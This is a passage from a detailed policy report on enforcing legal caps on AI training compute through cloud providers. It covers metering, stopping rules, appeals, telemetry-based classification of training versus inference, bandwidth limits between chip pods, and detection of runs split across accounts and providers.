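At that point, the developer would submit:

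- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- the expected utilization and number format
- the method and assumptions behind its compute estimate
- the shortest and longest likely duration
- the expected milestones and completion date

More detailed notices would follow after training and once the model was final.

The same moment would also work for a cap, because the provider can see the developer commit resources when it reserves a cluster. Heim and colleagues suggest that before a provider gives a developer access to the machines, it could ask for proof that the developer has notified the government. The regulator would then have an account of the job from each company. For the 90-day rental, the developer would forecast about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the cap, while the provider's record would show that the machines could perform up to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator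 would know months in advance that checking this run against the cap would depend on accurate metering.

Current booking times may leave a regulator too little time. Google accepts requests for GPU machines as little as 87 hours (about three and a half days) before the start time. A cap could require longer notice for large reservations only, so that small customers could still book at short notice.

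Some developers may also switch from separate training runs to continuous updates, in which case no single reservation marks the start of training. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice when they commit to a training programme they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

### Warnings and the stopping point

If the provider copied Google's alerts at 50% and 80%, the customer in the example would receive them on days 73 and 117. The second alert would leave it 29 days to finish the run, reduce its use or ask the regulator for a larger allowance.

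Meter readings arrive late, so a provider that relies on them alone has to stop the job slightly early. With readings that are a day old, the customer could have used up to 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP that the provider hasn't yet counted, or 1.7% of the cap, so the provider could stop the job when readings reach about 98% of the cap. At 40% utilization, the uncounted amount would be only 0.7%, while in 8-bit arithmetic the worst case doubles to 3.4%. Reserving every block at the ceiling prevents this overrun altogether.

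The delay would be far more serious if the provider left the counting to outside auditors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each large customer's total FLOP twice a year. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s could start just after one report, use the full 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and run for another month before the next. Reports at that interval can help a regulator audit the provider, but the provider has to use its own ledger to stop the job.

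### Saved states, grace periods and failed meters

Before the provider takes the machines away, the customer needs time to save a checkpoint. Slurm has a setting for this, a grace period for jobs that have to make way for others, but its default is zero. A grace period of an hour would add at most 0.07% of the cap, even if the 10,000 chips ran at full speed. The customer's own program would save the checkpoint, so the provider wouldn't have to read it.

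The provider must then keep the saved files. Google may delete machines at the end of a booking, depending on the customer's settings. That would be a harsh penalty if they held the only copy of a three-month run. Google's spending caps are a better model because they block new use but leave existing data intact. The regulator could require the provider to withhold the files from the customer until any dispute is settled, so that the customer can't resume the run elsewhere, but this would give the provider control over the customer's most valuable property.

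Meters also fail. Prakash and Sahoo's system can't admit a new job while its ledger is unavailable, because it has nowhere to record the reservation. A running job is harder to handle. The provider could stop it, which would penalize the customer for someone else's fault, or estimate its use until the meter works again. Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating from billed hours and a default utilization rate, or from power readings.

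The default rate determines whether the customer gains or loses when the meter fails. Suppose the meter fails for three days. If the provider deducts allowance at the ceiling rate, the customer loses 3.1% of the cap beyond what it used, or about four and a half days of training. If the provider uses a rate below the job's true utilization, the customer gains from every failure and might try to cause one. A sensible rule might be to deduct at the ceiling rate at first and restore the difference if other records, such as power readings, support a lower figure.

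### Who orders a stop, and who hears the appeal

If the law fixes the limit in advance, the provider's software can stop the job there without anyone having to decide, as it does for a spending cap. Someone does have to decide when the stop is based on suspicion, for example if the provider thinks a customer has misdescribed its work. Heim and colleagues note that the grounds for suspicion may also come from outside the provider, such as from police intelligence. They would let providers restrict suspicious work while an investigation continues, and they suggest pairing any new legal power to halt training runs with a process for appeals and corrective action.

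*SB 1047* would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's resources promptly, but its section on their duties didn't say when they had to do so. The fines for operators were also small. Prakash and Sahoo quote a public price of $3.93 per H100 per hour, at which 10,000 chips bring in about $39,000 an hour. The bill's maximum fine for a first violation, $50,000, equals about 76 minutes of that income. A provider that considered only money would have had little reason to turn away a customer who failed the checks.

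Wrongful stops are expensive too. At the same price, a week's pause costs about $6.6 million in rent for idle machines. Google's spending caps don't suspend fixed commitments, so a customer with a long-term contract keeps paying while its work is blocked. A legal cap would need a rule about who pays when the provider or the regulator has made a mistake, and a requirement that appeals be decided within days.

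Many appeals would be about facts that the records can settle, such as whether the provider charged the job to the wrong account, used the speed of a different chip in its calculation or counted 16-bit work as 8-bit. For each decision, Prakash and Sahoo's system records the version of the rule it applied, the projected use and the remaining balance, plus the size of the shortfall if it refuses or delays the job. An appeal body could check the calculation from this record without seeing the customer's code.

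The job need not stop completely during an appeal, since Heim and colleagues include reducing a customer's machines among the milder remedies. If the customer kept 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a week, it could use at most another 1.2% of the cap. That might be acceptable in a dispute over a meter reading, provided the model could still train on so few chips.

### What usage records reveal

A ledger of machine-hours can expose a secret project even though it contains no code, data or weights. The entry for the example job would show the company's rental of 10,000 H100s, the job's start date and the computation used so far. A competitor could use this to estimate the scale of the company's next model and guess when it would appear. A request for another 30 days would suggest that the work was late or that the company had decided to train for longer.

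Heim and colleagues regard such readings as metadata and expect that providers could collect them without greatly changing their policies, as long as their terms of service explained how they would use and store the data. They also note that European data-protection law mainly protects individuals and restricts information about companies less. That makes a reporting scheme easier to set up, but also means a developer can't count on privacy law to keep its plans secret.

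One reply is to collect less data. To enforce a cap, the regulator needs a customer's total and the evidence behind it, not a minute-by-minute record of every chip. It could receive monthly totals while the detailed readings stayed with the provider. A notice could also omit some details that Erben and colleagues want, such as the model's architecture and dataset size, because a hardware-based cap doesn't depend on them. *SB 1047* would have let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of information that identified an employee.

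Providers could also delete records sooner. *SB 1047* would have made operators keep records of their customer checks for seven years. Under a cap, the provider could delete detailed readings once the deadline for an appeal had passed, but somebody would have to keep the total for as long as the developer could continue training the same weights. Early deletion would leave investigators with less evidence if a violation came to light years later. Heim and colleagues value records partly because they help establish who was responsible after an incident.

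The regulator could also limit reporting to large customers. If providers reported only reservations above 10% of the cap, a customer with 640 H100s for 90 days would fall just below the threshold, and the regulator would never learn of the project. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects honest developers best, but the regulator would need spot checks to make sure providers reported paying customers they suspected.

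None of these measures hides a project from the provider, which needs the same records for billing. A developer that rents from a competitor reveals the size and timing of its training runs to that competitor even without a cap.

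## Checking whether a job is training

A meter that counts computation doesn't show what the computation was for. That doesn't matter if the cap covers all of a customer's computation, because every hour counts against the allowance. A cap on training alone needs a further check, since a customer could otherwise avoid the cap by describing a training job as inference.

Counting all computation toward the limit removes the need to check whether a job is training, but it also restricts customers who train nothing. A company that rents 10,000 H100s to answer questions from the public, and runs them at 20% utilization, would use up the 5 × 10^25 FLOP allowance from the earlier examples in about 293 days. A rule-maker that wants to avoid restricting such services has to exempt inference, which requires someone to distinguish it from training.

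A provider can judge what a job is doing from the machines' physical activity, a method called workload classification. Alternatively, it can reduce the need for classification by connecting the machines in a way that makes large training runs impractical.

### How training differs from inference

Training and inference both begin with a forward pass, in which the model processes an input and produces an output. Inference ends there. In training, the chips then perform a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and an optimizer update, which makes the adjustments. These extra phases affect several readings.

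| Reading | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Rises and falls in a regular cycle as the steps repeat | Depends on when requests arrive and how long they are |
| Memory | Holds the weights, their adjustments and the optimizer's own records | Holds the weights and temporary data for each conversation |
| Communication | Groups of chips regularly exchange adjustments to the weights | Groups of chips mostly receive requests and send answers |

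Rahman and Tajdari (2026) state in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and therefore about three times as much energy. They consider this a physical constraint that no developer can avoid. But a provider that doesn't inspect the workload can't count its tokens, so it can't tell from energy use alone whether a job is training or running inference on three times as many tokens.

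The optimizer update is more distinctive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that it did most to make training recognisable from a chip's power draw. The chip probably spends this phase waiting for its memory, so its power briefly drops.

To tell training from inference, a classifier has to look at how a chip's activity changes over time, because the two can look alike in a single snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately difficult inference set-ups on an H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. Reading a long prompt, for example, can keep a chip's arithmetic units about as busy as training does.

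### Nine readings a second apart

Before 2026, classifiers trained on data such as records from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey. The survey found that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on jobs that customers had disguised. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June.

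They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide:

- the share of time the chip is busy
- the share of time its memory is busy
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two readings)
- the data sent to and received from the rest of the server (two readings)

The software took each of the nine readings once a second, which had no measurable effect on the jobs. The more detailed profiling tools in some other proposals can make a job take 13 to 54 times as long. None of the readings contains code, training data or weights.

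Rahman and Tajdari collected the readings during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data-centre accelerator.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Language models and image recognition; 421 of the runs were disguised |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition and image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips |

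Their software divides the readings into short windows, 30 seconds long for the main results, and calculates 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, here a set of 400 decision trees that vote, then labels each window. In the version they recommend, one forest classifies the work as AI or not, and a second classifies it as training or inference. The second uses patterns over time rather than absolute levels of power and memory, so that it doesn't just learn to recognize particular chips and models.

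| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows that the classifier labelled correctly |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that it labelled as training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it labelled as training |

Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on ordinary jobs on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate whichever model they left out. After training on a single consumer chip, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need examples from a range of hardware. The classifier was right about 92% of the time on average on kinds of disguised training it had not seen before, but only 43% of the time on the hardest kind.

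### How far the results extend

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at once, all in one server. A 10,000-chip job would fill 1,250 such servers and would use as many chip-hours in 42 seconds as their whole experiment did, about 117. They expect large runs to be easier to recognise, because thousands of chips have to exchange data in a regular pattern, but they haven't tested this.

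The results also depend on which workloads the researchers tested. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights, and they didn't include an inference service with many simultaneous users, which is the workload a provider would most need to distinguish from large training runs. They also tested only Nvidia chips, although Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make accelerators.

The readings must also be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a customer who rents machines can't alter the system that takes the readings. A developer that owns the machines could falsify the readings unless special hardware protected them.

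An outside sensor would make this harder. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. Accuracy changed little when they kept only one in every 256 measurements.

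However, they tested a single chip, and every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A step in training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update. Somebody would also have to install and guard the probes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another approach, which uses the timing of calculations and memory access as signs of activity when an enforcer can trust neither the chip nor its host computer.

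Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that a general classifier would work against a government determined to cheat, because the government's models, software and chips might differ from those the classifier was trained on. They suggest letting inspectors see the code temporarily while they record the readings that approved jobs produce. The inspectors would then compare new readings with those records and ask to see code again only if the two didn't match. This could work well if most chips run a few common inference jobs. But it requires inspecting content at the start, and again whenever the operator introduces a new type of job.

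### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier can flag more non-training jobs than training jobs when training jobs are rare. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training, a classifier with 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate would flag nearly all 20 of them and about 30 of the other 980. About 60% of its flags would be wrong.

In the experiment, by contrast, 97% of the flags were right. The share was higher because 62% of the runs were training, compared with 2% in the example.

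The example is only illustrative because Rahman and Tajdari give error rates for 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A 30-day job contains 86,400 windows, and a provider could wait until most of them looked like training before flagging the job. That would remove occasional errors but not consistent ones. An unusual inference service, for example, might look like training in every window.

A provider can reduce false alarms by checking only large jobs. If 950 of the 1,000 jobs were too small to threaten the cap, and the 20 training jobs were among the other 50, the same rates would give about 20 correct flags and one false flag. The classifier also gives a probability for each window, so the provider could raise the threshold for flagging, at the risk of missing more training.

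When a job is flagged as possible training, the provider should investigate rather than shut it down, because training is legal within the cap and the customer may have declared it. The provider should first compare the flag with the customer's usage profile. If the customer declared inference, the provider can ask for an explanation and check it against other records, such as the job's internet traffic.

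The provider usually has time to ask the customer about a job before stopping it. In a week, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization use about 5% of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP cap. The provider could count the job as training until the customer answers, then restore the allowance if the explanation holds up. This avoids the harm of wrongly stopping a job.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

An enforcer could rely less on classifiers by limiting connection speeds between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code.

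This would restrict large training runs far more than inference, because training sends much more data between pods. When pods split the training data, they have to combine their adjustments after each step, with one adjustment for every weight. A pod doing only inference just has to receive requests and send answers.

Scher and Thiergart calculate the bandwidth each pod needs for Llama 3.1 405B. In training, the model's 405 billion adjustments take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. With a step every 6.2 seconds, each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. In inference, a pod could read about 40,000 tokens per second. A token takes up at most 17 bits, so 85 kilobytes per second is enough.

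They then allow for training methods that communicate less, assuming that developers could compress the adjustments 100-fold and exchange them once every 100 steps, which would reduce traffic 10,000-fold. To slow even that kind of training about 100-fold, they suggest a limit of one megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second).

| Use of the link | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
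| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 megabytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Inference | 85 kilobytes |

Each pod could still train a model by itself. At 40% utilization, a pod of 128 H100s would take about 31 years to perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an isolated pod would be unlikely to exceed a cap of that size. But it would take only about 229 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest strict limit in the published proposals. An enforcer with a cap that low would need smaller pods or another form of checking.

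The limit would also cause trouble for legitimate users. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at one megabit per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that opens a fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. The enforcer would have to make sure customers used it only to load models, since a pod could also exchange training results while the connection was open. Services that generate images or video might need more capacity than the limit allows.

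Text services could also exceed the limit, because newer models need less computation per token. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 23.4 billion weights for each token, about one-seventeenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. If a pod could process 17 times as many tokens with Beam, inference would need about 1.5 megabytes per second, well over the limit. Compression might solve this, since Scher and Thiergart think a token could be compressed to less than one bit.

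### Training with less communication

Training methods have improved since Scher and Thiergart's calculation. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, which carried at most 500 megabits per second in and 110 out. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. They trained separately for 30 steps, then exchanged adjustments to the weights, compressed more than 146-fold. Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time training.

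A limit set at normal broadband speeds would therefore not have stopped this run, but a limit of one megabit per second would have slowed it greatly. In 70 seconds, a 500-megabit-per-second connection can download about 4.4 gigabytes. At one megabit per second, the same download would take almost ten hours, making each round about 28 times as long. The slowdown could be greater, because the stated compression implies that participants downloaded more than 4.4 gigabytes per round.

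A Google team tried a different method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), in which several groups of chips train independently and exchange one part of the model at a time while they keep training. The team simulated training a model with 5 billion weights in two data centres, with training steps that each took one second. To keep the chips computing 90% of the time, ordinary training needed a connection of 104 gigabits per second. The new method needed 0.43 gigabits per second, about 240 times less.

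The lowest bandwidth requirement in any of the team's simulations was 30 megabits per second, with longer steps and chips that computed only half the time. That is 30 times the suggested limit, even though the simulated model had only about one-eightieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. The team also used the method outside simulations to train a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips across the United States, at about the same speed as in a single data centre.

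Neither method reaches the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Multiplying the savings as they did gives a reduction of about 4,400-fold for Lidin and colleagues' run. The suggested limit would therefore still hinder both methods, though by a smaller margin than the original gap between training and inference suggests. Scher and Thiergart say their figures are illustrative and that an enforcer would have to adjust the limit as methods improve.

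Developers can also divide a model by its layers, so that each pod handles a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. This can need much less communication than combining adjustments for the whole model. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 pods under the suggested limit could train on about 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Even a further 100-fold improvement would leave the pods about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training run.

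A bigger weakness is that the limit permits inference. If developers use most of their computation to generate training text rather than to update weights, slow connections will not hinder most of the work.

### Reinforcement learning combines the two

Reinforcement learning combines inference, when the model attempts tasks, with training, when the developer uses the scored attempts to update the weights. The updated model then makes the next attempts. If the same chips do both jobs in turn, their readings alternate between inference and training patterns, and a 30-second window may show only one.

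Developers can also run inference and update the model on separate machines. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning for roughly four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, during which Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. For every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran inference. A classifier applied to each chip separately could correctly label 80% to 84% of them as inference, even though all of them were helping to train one model.

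This could determine whether a run breaks a cap. At full 16-bit speed, all 10,500 chips could perform about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in four weeks, above the 5 × 10^25 cap in the earlier examples. The chips that updated the weights could perform only about 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' counting rule includes the attempts, so a provider that exempted every chip labelled as inference would leave out most of the computation it should count.

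Traffic between machines can help show whether a job is training. As Beam's weights changed, the inference machines repeatedly fetched new copies from the training machines. A full copy is about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. An ordinary inference service doesn't need to reload its model so often, so a provider that noticed these transfers could treat both groups of machines as one job. It could do this from traffic volumes, without reading the weights.

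Weight transfers wouldn't reveal every machine involved in a training job. For some tasks, Reflection used a separate judge model to review the attempts. The judge's weights never changed, so the machines running it received no updates. To connect those machines to the job, a provider would have to notice where the requests they received came from, or rely on the developer to declare them.

Slow connections between pods would obstruct this kind of training. At one megabit per second, sending a full copy of Beam to an inference pod would take about 93 days. If a fast connection opened every 48 hours, the pod could receive new weights each time, but it would make attempts with an outdated model between openings. Slow connections would do much less to stop a developer from generating a large set of attempts with a fixed model and training on them later. To count that computation as training,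 the enforcer would need to know what happened to the text after it left the pod.

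## Adding up use across accounts, providers and time

A provider can meter and classify every job correctly and still miss a breach of the cap, because each job may be only part of a larger run. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 47 days from each of three providers. At full rated speed, each rental comes to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, below a cap of 10^26. If all three jobs train the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20% over the cap, but no provider could tell from its own records.

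Compute structuring means dividing or altering computing work to avoid a rule based on its size or type. The name comes from banking, where customers sometimes break up a large transaction so that each piece stays below the amount a bank must report. A developer could spread a training run over time or over several sites at once, or disguise it as other work. Using several providers isn't suspicious in itself, since one provider may not have enough chips available.

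*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes two procedures for detecting structuring. Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions about providers and developers, and didn't test the procedures on real or simulated jobs. The assumptions about what providers can record come mostly from Heim and colleagues, whose paper Fist co-wrote.

### Sorting jobs into three classes

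The first procedure uses the customer's declaration and three numbers from the provider's records: the maximum number of operations the hardware could perform during the job, the speed (that number divided by the job's duration), and the bandwidth between machines.

1. If the customer declares the job as training, the provider classes it as training.
2. If the customer declares anything else, the provider compares the three numbers with set thresholds.
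3. If all three reach their thresholds, the provider classes the job as training anyway.
4. If only one or two do, the job is "potentially training".
5. If none does, it is "non-training".

A customer therefore gains nothing by labeling a large training job as inference. This approach is cruder than a classifier that tracks a chip's power and memory use from second to second. But Seferis and Fist argue that the cruder approach is hard to fool, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. The drawback is that a large inference service on a well-connected cluster also counts as training.

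For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest examining single jobs from about 10^24. A provider that ignored everything below 10^26 would discard all three jobs in the example before anyone could add them up. With the lower cutoff, a run that reaches the threshold could be split into about 100 equal jobs and each would still be examined.

They don't lower the speed and bandwidth thresholds in the same way, because they say these quantities don't add up across jobs. For speed, that is true only of jobs that run one after another. Two equal jobs running at the same time have twice the combined speed of one.

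### Combining the jobs

The second procedure takes all of a customer's jobs that might be training and examines every period between the first start and the last finish. It adds up jobs that follow one another, then jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and finally both kinds together. It marks the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the total divided by the time reaches the speed threshold.

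Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. They assume that developers won't wait that long, since a typical run takes about 100 days and the longest practical one about 18 months. If the frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the minimum time is three years, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The table applies this threshold to the three jobs, treating a single job as a sequence of one.

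| How the three jobs run | Total that counts | Speed | Reaches 10^26 FLOP? | Reaches the speed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^18 | Yes | Yes |
| Together, exchanging much data | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^19 | Yes | Yes |
| Together, exchanging little data | 4 × 10^25 each | 9.9 × 10^18 | No | Yes |

The speed test catches all three arrangements, but it would also catch anyone who rented about 1,070 H100s. At the public price Prakash and Sahoo quote, $3.93 per chip per hour, that costs about $100,000 a day. Many companies with no plans to train frontier models can afford that for a week or two. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because few companies can finance frontier training, but their speed threshold could also catch many companies that can't.

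More basically, the procedure adds successive jobs together without establishing that one continued the work of another. A customer who trained three separate models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each would get the same result, even though a cap on each model allows this. An inspector would have to find out whether the later jobs started from the earlier weights, which billing records can't show. The regulator could avoid the question by capping each customer's total, or it could count the jobs together unless the developer proved that they were separate.

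The procedure as written also covers only jobs that are running or booked, so a cap would need a version that includes finished jobs.

### How many providers must take part

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and say the exact number doesn't matter. The assumption is reasonable for a whole run of 10^26 FLOP. But about 380 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and far more companies can supply that many. A scheme that examines jobs of this size has to include all of those companies.

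The number of providers also affects how much computation can go unreported. Suppose each provider reports only customers whose use exceeds 10^24 FLOP. With ten providers, a customer's unreported total can't exceed 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. With 100 providers, it could reach the cap.

Heim and colleagues offer a different reason for optimism. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last, so if a threshold is set just above current models, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers to stay under it. The developer would struggle to find that many with enough chips and to use them unnoticed. This argument has weakened since 2024, because Anthropic's 2026 models show that a developer can advance without such a jump. A developer that needs only slightly more compute than the threshold allows can split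 the training between two providers.

### Training across distant sites

When parts of a run happen at the same time, the second procedure can connect them only if they exchange a lot of data. Seferis and Fist knew of training methods that reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but only in experiments with models of up to a billion weights on four servers. They argued that even after a 1,000-fold reduction, a frontier run's traffic would be large, regular and easy to notice. They conceded that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently.

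Training across distant sites has since grown well beyond those experiments. Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-weight model trained over ordinary internet connections, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman (2026) identifies it in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* as the largest published run of its type. The run's methods cut traffic about 4,400-fold. Seferis and Fist would set their data threshold a few orders of magnitude below ordinary training traffic. If that meant a factor of 1,000, a run with as little traffic as Covenant-72B would fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch such a run but also connect more unrelated jobs.

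The run was still small, at about 0.5% of a 10^26 FLOP cap and half the lowest strict limit in the published proposals. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

Pluralis Research used even more scattered hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For each unit of available computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. The run took only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

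A run like this also makes it harder to decide whose allowance the compute should count against. Each contributor's machine held only one section of the model, and no participant had the complete weights. If the regulator counted each contributor's share separately, nobody would come near a cap. However, Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines to the run and assigned them to sections, so a regulator could hold the company responsible for the total.

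These methods also make a run harder to stop. With the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, if one group of chips stalls, the others carry on, and the stalled group receives the updates it missed when it returns. A provider that shut down its part of such a run would only slow the run, so several providers would have to act together to stop it.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet-based runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and at those rates the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought frontier-scale runs were technically feasible but doubted that such projects would gather enough chips this decade. Covenant-72B was no larger than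 the biggest runs already under way in 2025, and the Pluralis run was much smaller, so neither continued the 20-fold growth. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) found promising results for models with a few billion weights, but no clear evidence of how costs change as models grow and sites move further apart.

Splitting a run across sites can also gain a developer nothing, because it makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites evidence that training on eight separate groups of machines instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A developer that spread 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over eight sites would get a model about as good as one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in one place, which the cap allows anyway. Structuring of this kind helps only if the developer goes far over the limit. Running jobs one after another avoids this loss.

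Rahman's modelling suggests that a determined, well-funded developer could train large models across many small sites without the heavy data exchange that detection relies on. The estimates are uncertain at frontier scale because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much and recommends a registry of chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Whistleblowing suits the problem well because a run across many sites needs more staff, any of whom could report it.

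### Identifying the customer behind the account

Adding up a developer's compute use doesn't work if the developer appears under different names. Seferis and Fist assume that providers can identify their customers from ordinary account records, which are easy to falsify. Heim and colleagues add that AI can now produce plausible fake identity documents.

Avellar and Grunewald set out a stricter know-your-customer check for high-risk buyers of AI chips, which cloud providers could adapt. The seller would collect:

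- the company's legal name, registration number and address
- its parent companies, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, with the percentage each one holds
- the names of its directors, top executives and large shareholders
- the intended use and the location of the machines

The seller or an auditor would compare these with government lists of restricted companies, using commercial software that searches corporate filings for hidden links. The seller would then certify the result to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the software can miss links in a complex corporate structure if its data is old or incomplete. They also want independent auditors to review the checks, because a seller may prefer not to look too closely at a good customer. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

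Enforcing a cap requires working out whether two customers are really one. This is harder than checking customers against a list of forbidden parties, as in export screening, because neither customer needs to be on any list. The rule also has to say how much ownership is enough to combine their use. Suppose a company owns all of one AI laboratory and 20% of another. If only a fifth of the second laboratory's compute counts against the company's allowance, the company could direct a large run there and use little of that allowance. If the full amount counts against every investor, ordinary investments in several developers could use up a cloud company's allowance even if it trained nothing. Heim and colleagues point to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. A test based on control, such as who appoints the directors or decides what to train,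 would avoid both problems but require more investigation. The US limit of November 2026 has its own aggregation rule.

Ownership records can't help when two independent companies work on the same model. One could train it halfway and sell the weights to the other, and a check of ownership would correctly find two separate customers. To cover this case, the total has to include all the computation used to train the weights, whichever company used it. The buyer would have to declare how much had been used before the sale, and the regulator could compare that figure with the seller's entries.

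### False matches

More aggressive matching catches more disguised customers but also links unrelated companies, perhaps because they share an investor or a registered address. Two hundred large customers form 19,900 possible pairs, so wrongly linking one pair in a thousand would produce about 20 false matches.

If two unrelated companies had each used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a false match would make them appear to have broken the cap together, and their providers would refuse them further work. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in classifying workloads may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator, and the same caution applies to matching accounts. A match should therefore start an inquiry. The regulator could require evidence of common control before merging two accounts, and show both companies the evidence for the match so that they can dispute it.

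Data traffic can also make separate jobs look like one. Two jobs may exchange large files because both customers use the same public dataset or storage service. A provider could reduce such errors by requiring repeated exchanges in both directions before it treats two jobs as one.

### A ledger that providers share

Once the regulator knows which accounts belong together, somebody has to add up their use. Avellar and Grunewald propose twice-yearly FLOP reports, which they call compute provisioning audits. The reports would give BIS or an accredited auditor each provider's figures, backed by billing and usage records. They had in mind a possible condition on exports of American chips that would limit how much compute foreign cloud companies could supply to customers outside the United States. They call the audits novel, meaning that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

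They also recognize that customers could spread work across providers, and suggest a platform where cloud companies share information. Their precedent is Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions tell one another about suspected money laundering. Sharing under that section is voluntary, which would weaken a compute cap because a provider that stayed out could attract customers who wanted to avoid the count.

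Reports twice a year would come too late to prevent a breach. To prevent one, the ledger would have to work like a single provider's admission check, with every provider reserving allowance before it starts a job. Nobody appears to have built such a ledger for compute.

| Request | Allowance left before it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 | Admit |
| Provider B, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 | Admit |
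| Provider C, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | Refuse, or shorten from 47 days to 23 |

As with a single provider, the ledger has to process requests one at a time. The audits could still show whether a provider had left jobs out.

Competition law limits who may see the entries. Cloud companies are rivals, and a shared list of customers and usage would show each where the others' business comes from. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests that information should flow only from companies to the government. Under that design, provider C would send its request to the regulator and learn only whether the remaining allowance covered it. A refusal would still reveal that the customer had been using a lot of compute elsewhere, so the regulator should answer only requests the customer has authorized.

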